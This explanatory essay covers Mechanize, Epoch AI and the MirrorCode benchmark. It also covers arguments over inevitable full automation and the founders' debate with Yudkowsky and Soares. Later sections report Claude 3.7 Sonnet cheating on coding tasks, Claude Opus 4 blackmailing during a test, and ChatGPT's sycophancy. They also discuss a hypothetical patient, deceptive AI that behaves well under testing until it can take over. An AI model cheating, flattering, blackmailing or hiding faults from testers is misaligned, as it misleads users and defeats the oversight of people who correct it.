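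Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, works in much the same way but tests models instead of training them. The model can run the original program and read its documentation but cannot see its source code. Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases on average, so a model cannot pass by storing a table of correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

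The best AI versions of that program passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which shows why the scoring rule matters in training. A model rewarded only for an exact match would get nothing for this almost perfect work, while one rewarded for the share of tests passed would get nearly the full reward and gain little by fixing the last error.

### How much practice a model would need

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil base their estimate of the amount of training on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours. Their essay gives this as "six years", which assumes working around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take 25 years.

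They estimate that this stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Raising it to 6 × 10²⁶, comparable to what leading developers use for pretraining, would be a thousandfold increase. If practice grows in proportion, the model needs tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years around the clock, or 25,000 working years. This assumes that developers reuse each task as often as DeepSeek did and let the model attempt it as many times. They say they cannot predict how often developers will reuse tasks or how many attempts they will allow. They settle on roughly 10,000 years and compare this to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*.

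A thousand times DeepSeek's 50,000 hours is 50 million hours. If a program like MirrorCode's bioinformatics one takes 2 to 17 weeks at 40 hours a week, filling that time would require between 74,000 and 625,000 programs of its size. Existing software could supply many of them, but each would need its own tests, and MirrorCode uses hundreds or thousands of tests per program.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom have to copy existing software exactly. They also doubt that replication training will be enough for full automation. A model might build complex software from a precise specification and still be unable to manage a project or plan outside programming. They see the method as a step toward some later one.

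AI has improved quickly at this kind of task. Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers, who say that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, though every model still failed the most complex tasks. Some of the success may come from memory, since the original programs are open source and the models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of it, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

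It is unclear from the scores whether developers used replication training to achieve them. The scores do show that AI can now complete weeks of human work when a computer can check the result, and METR's findings at Anthropic also come mostly from tasks with clear answers. The comparison with GPT-3 holds only if practice on such tasks carries over to work that nobody can score automatically. Until it does, the method will work better for programming than for most other jobs. Programming is a large part of AI research, so Mechanize's own approach is a reason to expect AI research to speed up before shops and schools do.

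### Is full automation inevitable?

In October 2025 the three founders went further in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival. Their argument has four parts.

They begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom stops a technology, but weaker evidence about what governments can do, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium or telephones.

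The founders also point to convergence between isolated societies. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had independently developed irrigation, currency, cities laid out in grids and professional armies. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, although even a handcart would have saved labour. Roman builders made exceptionally durable concrete, but the knowledge was then lost for nearly two thousand years. The founders could answer that every society eventually got the wheel, but if "inevitable" allows for gaps of centuries, it is little help in deciding what to expect or do in this century.

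The third part concerns bans. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples. The founders answer that countries could give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their rule is therefore that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, which is a narrower claim than the image of the stream suggests.

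Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always decide afterwards that a technology people gave up was not decisive. That goes too far, since one can often judge in advance how large an advantage would be and how quickly it would come. His example of renewable energy is a stronger objection. Solar power was once a poor substitute for fossil fuels, and governments and investors paid to develop it until it could compete. If people can create substitutes on purpose, whether a technology has one is partly a matter of choice. The founders' own example of nuclear weapons also supports their claim only in part. Efforts to stop the weapons' spread failed in several countries, but only nine countries have them today, and many more could have built them.

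Finally, the founders argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete tools that assist them. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago hopes that AI that assists people can stay competitive, because it has more potential customers, which lets its makers improve it faster. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building such AI, so he and the founders each have a commercial interest in the future they predict. His argument explains why these tools may do well for years, but it gives an employer little reason to keep a worker once a replacement is cheaper.

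Laws could still require human workers, but the founders argue that competition between countries would discourage this, since any nation that refused AI would fall behind. Patel asked what would happen if the United States embargoed a country that was growing explosively. Besiroglu agreed that such an embargo was plausible once AI's power had become obvious, but added that other countries would also be tempted to copy the successful one. Competition is a strong pressure, though its strength depends partly on what the largest countries agree among themselves.

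The stream metaphor also leaves out how much can depend on a few people. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. If he had followed procedure, nuclear war might have begun. A single accident in the Soviet Union turned much of the public against nuclear power, while the US Navy ran hundreds of reactors safely. These cases show that a technology's consequences can depend on individual decisions and institutions, though not that people can keep the technology from ever arriving. Those consequences matter more to most people than the order of inventions.

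Besiroglu would reply that the transition to AI will involve so many companies that economic forces will outweigh anyone's choices. He accepted in the interview that people would have much more leverage if the important developments happened in a few laboratories. His case for inevitability therefore relies on his case for broad automation, and METR's findings at Anthropic weaken both.

### From inevitable to worth hastening

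Even if full automation is certain, it doesn't follow that anyone should hasten it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die sooner. Drago asks why a company would recruit people to cause something that is bound to happen, and notes that Marx also campaigned for a revolution he considered historically inevitable. The founders can consistently answer that people can still affect when automation happens, but they then need a separate argument for making it happen early.

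Barnett and colleagues expect automating all work to bring material abundance, far longer lives and an end to chronic pain. Besiroglu told Patel that a one-year delay might cost people now alive on the order of tens of trillions of dollars in consumption. Erdil added that 100 million or more of them might die for each year of delay. His figure looks too high, since about 60 million people now die each year from all causes, but even a much lower death toll would be enormous.

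These arguments assume that automation will go well and that extra time wouldn't make it go better, but not that it is inevitable. Patel objected that even a slightly better chance of success could outweigh a year of benefits. Besiroglu said it was unclear that going slower would improve the odds. He also gives more weight to benefits that would come soon, because he thinks people can predict the near-term effects of their actions far better than the distant ones.

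The near-term benefits are uncertain as well, especially for people who live on their wages. Drago quotes Barnett's earlier estimate that wages have a two-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within a century. Mechanize expects redistribution, investments and charity to support people, and has cited Qatar as an encouraging example. Drago answers that in most countries that depend on oil, the rulers prosper while ordinary people do badly, because the state does not need their work.

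If automation is inevitable, any one company can also take less credit for it. If a rival would otherwise have built the same thing a month later, Mechanize has made automation arrive only a month sooner. Assuming automation is worth $30 trillion a year, which is within the range Besiroglu suggested, that month would be worth $2.5 trillion if automation goes well. If it goes badly, Mechanize will have brought the harm forward by a month.

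## The dispute over Mechanize and AI risk

Besiroglu announced Mechanize on X in mid-April 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding* quotes the launch release, in which the company said it would make "virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data" for automating the whole economy. The company thought AI models were still too unreliable for most paid work and too likely to fail at carrying out long plans. It expected practice in simulated jobs to fix these problems, and it wanted the resulting growth to arrive as soon as possible.

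The company planned to start with office work, since manual jobs need robots. Dyos reported that Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". That could be true for years while automation is partial, but not once it is complete, because no such roles would remain. Besiroglu had already told Hear This Idea that wages might eventually collapse.

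Mechanize's investors include Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil the month Mechanize launched, is also an investor. His stake is a possible conflict of interest, although he disputed many of their claims in the interview.

Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, replied to Besiroglu's post, "You are a traitor." Her accusation combines the complaint that the company would do harm with the claim that its founders owed something to people worried about AI risk.

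### Speeding up dangerous AI

If advanced AI might kill or disempower people, a company that speeds up its development leaves less time to make it safe. The founders' defenders answered that the three men did not believe the danger was large and were acting accordingly. This clears them of hypocrisy, but their company could do just as much damage if they are sincerely mistaken.

One of Mechanize's investors offered a better defence, saying they were far more worried about the "geniuses in a data center" that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want than about AI that does economically useful work. Another defender pointed out that some kinds of AI progress are less dangerous than others, and that a stronger chess program, for example, endangers nobody.

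Critics doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also automating AI research, since that research is part of the economy. Some also thought that full automation made safety more important. People who own land or machines usually gain more by trading with workers than by robbing them, because the owners need the workers' labor. If AI did all the work, whoever controlled it would lose that reason to leave other people's property alone.

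### What the founders owed Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI had received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that treats AI risk as a priority, and in early 2023 it was raising funds to cover its work until September 2025. If its leaders became less worried about AI during that time, donors may have kept funding research by people who no longer shared their concern. One critic suggested that such an organisation might have to return unspent money or pass it on.

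The donors have a weak case for a refund unless Epoch AI promised more than research. They paid for data and forecasts, and they got them. Barnett had argued publicly against the usual case for AI risk for years before Mechanize launched, so his employer and its funders could have known his views. His views are the best documented, but Besiroglu and Erdil had also distanced themselves from the AI safety community in podcasts.

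Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch AI to use its benchmarks. The question would matter if Mechanize had taken material Epoch AI owned, but Habryka did not claim that it had. The overlap in staff is better documented. Barnett had already left Epoch AI, but Erdil wrote that he and Besiroglu would stay for about another month. During that time, they were still working for an institute that measures AI companies' products after publicly launching an AI company themselves.

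Dyos also quotes an X user who took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch AI's research "was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Epoch AI publishes its research, so AI developers can use it, as can their opponents, including MIRI, which does. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, has similarly said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts he disagrees with, rely heavily on the institute's work.

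### FrontierMath and Epoch AI's neutrality

Many critics already distrusted Epoch AI because of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that it had built with dozens of mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Only then did Epoch AI disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians had not known who was funding the work.

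Besiroglu responded for Epoch AI in January 2025, saying it had been a mistake not to be more open and that the institute should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch AI was keeping some back for independent tests.

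Epoch AI had accepted a secrecy clause that stopped outsiders from judging a conflict of interest for themselves, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Three months later, Besiroglu, who had apologised for the secrecy, announced a company that would make benchmarks and training material for AI developers. Benchmarks and RL environments are closely related, since both consist of tasks with a way of scoring them. The less suspicious explanation is that difficult benchmarks are expensive and AI companies are among the few customers willing to pay for them.

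Epoch AI worsened the dispute by reposting the launch announcement and wishing the founders luck. Sevilla then said that he supported faster AI development on balance. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing control. He said that these were his own views and that his staff held a range of others. He had co-founded Epoch AI to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

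Sevilla also wrote that explosive growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a big difference to his older relatives. He would refuse to wait a century to lower the chance of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made a bad outcome 100 times less likely. Some critics thought someone in his position should be as impartial as a public official. But Epoch AI can't speed up AI for one family, so in practice he was putting people alive today ahead of future generations. Many people share that preference, which makes almost any long delay seem not worth the reduction in risk.

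Publishing findings that its founders would dislike is a better test of the institute's neutrality, and it has done so since Besiroglu left. For example, Ho wrote in a 2026 article for Epoch AI that the estimates of algorithmic progress he had produced with Besiroglu were misleading.

### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

The founders answered their critics directly in November 2025, shortly after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligent AI trained with present methods would have strange goals and would kill everyone while pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They accept that nobody can be expected to produce a murderous superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to predict something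 about the weaker systems that people can already study.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list real behaviour that they consider evidence of alien drives, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 during a test and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way. They add that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

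A GreaterWrong commenter who signs as S.K. responded to the essay point by point. S.K. argues that no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also mentions the fixation on spirals that some versions of ChatGPT and Claude developed, which is hard to describe as a human drive. Even human drives would be little comfort, S.K. adds, given what Germans did under the Nazis.

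S.K.'s first point defends the theory, but if hostile and friendly models would both behave well today, their good behaviour is weak evidence for either side. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would let someone suspect a coworker who brings in cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison is unfair because people have long experience with coworkers who could easily poison them but almost never do, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could overpower humanity.

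### Evolution and upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which shaped people to survive and reproduce but also gave them a hard-to-predict taste for ice cream. The founders answer that selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, acts on the whole network. They think training is more like upbringing. Children who grow up where everybody condemns lending at interest can be expected to condemn it too.

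The founders are right that gradient descent gives developers much finer control. But it controls how the model responds to training examples, and different motives can produce the same response. S.K. points to extramarital sex, which many people learn to condemn and have anyway. Lending is an awkward example too, because bankers in medieval Europe had learned the Church's ban but still wanted the profit, so they hid interest in currency exchanges.

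### One critical try

The most important disagreement is about trial and error. Cars and aeroplanes became safer because engineers studied failures and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence, because engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to win a conflict, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI that could win. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide between the two kinds of AI. They point out that Microsoft is hard to control but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. They think language models became more obedient in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

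Gradual progress in AI helps, but there will still be a first time when some system, or a group of them, could win. Earlier systems might give a useful warning if an impatient AI with bad goals acted too soon and was caught, but a patient one would cooperate until it could succeed.

Suppose each round of testing removes nine tenths of the faults that testers can see. Three rounds would leave one in a thousand of those faults, but no number of rounds would remove a fault that appears only when the AI has a real chance of winning. S.K. adds that leading models probably know when they are being tested, which makes this kind of fault easier to miss.

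Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that such faults are likely, not just possible. Their book's title claims near certainty, which the problem of the first try doesn't establish. That problem does mean that success at fixing chatbots is weaker evidence about superintelligence than the founders suggest.

### Are the faults rare and fixable?

Barnett and colleagues consider sycophancy and reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Both risks are measurable, and Yudkowsky and Soares list an example of each in their appendix: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.

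A model that cheats regularly fits poorly with the founders' claim that bad behaviour is rare. Rare cheating is also less reassuring at scale, since an agent that cheated on one task in a thousand would cheat 1,000 times in a million tasks. And a low rate of cheating in tests could mean either that a model no longer tends to cheat or that it has learned to recognise tests.

The ChatGPT episode is better evidence for the founders' claim that developers can fix such faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained about the flattery, and promised to check later models for sycophancy. This is the cycle of failure and repair that Barnett and colleagues describe.

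The same episode also supports the other side's argument. S.K. points out that flattering users broke OpenAI's own written rules for its models, so training had rewarded behavior the company did not want. Users noticed because the chatbot flattered them openly, whereas a patient, deceptive AI would hide its faults. The fix worked because society could survive the failure, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that failures will always be survivable.

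### Would a peaceful takeover be bad?

A reply to Yudkowsky and Soares does not address the fear that humans will lose power without a fight. Jan Kulveit, who studies this possibility, believed that at least one of Mechanize's founders held unusual moral views. As he understood them, an AI would matter morally simply because it had goals, so replacing humanity with AI would be no great loss. He also thought the company's promises of medical cures avoided the question of what people would do in a fully automated economy.

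Barnett, answering for himself, said that he objects to AI seizing power by force, which he thinks unlikely. If people handed over power voluntarily, through law and trade, he thinks the result would probably be good or at least neutral. Kulveit had pointed to a comment from about two years earlier in which Barnett called a gradual loss of human control "very bad". Barnett replied that he had worded it poorly and that his views had changed less than Kulveit supposed.

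Another commenter asked what would happen if AI systems legally bought up farmland until people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad, but thought an automated economy would be rich enough to prevent it easily. That assumes someone will choose to share the wealth. Two people could also expect the same peaceful handover but disagree about whether to welcome it, and no safety test could settle that disagreement. Besiroglu may not share Barnett's views.

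### What became of Mechanize

Mechanize set out to automate every job but spent its first year mainly on programming. It built reinforcement learning environments for developers of the most advanced models. In these environments, an AI agent adds features to software, deploys applications or debugs unfamiliar code. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for Nintendo's Game Boy Advance. The company had raised $9.1 million in April at a valuation of $500 million, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

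By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times that valuation. Dina (2026) relayed the news from Business Insider in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The price would come to more than $40 million for each of the company's about 35 employees. Under the terms being discussed, Mechanize would stay independent and keep its technology, while Google would license it non-exclusively and hire some of the staff.

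Google had completed the deal by 12 September, and more than ten engineers had reportedly moved to Google DeepMind, joining Besiroglu, who had moved there in August. Sina does not give the final price. It reports that the new arrivals work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's pretraining and its final training, and that Google hopes they will help it compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize has a new chief executive, Assadi, and expects to continue its other business without its founding team.

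This outcome undermines the investor's claim that Mechanize was a safer bet than "geniuses in a data center". Better programming agents are useful for AI research, and Besiroglu now works for one of the companies competing to build the most capable models. The investor could reply that Google would have made similar progress without Besiroglu and a dozen or so engineers. But that would mean Mechanize had made little difference, and the investor originally defended it by saying it would take AI in a less dangerous direction.
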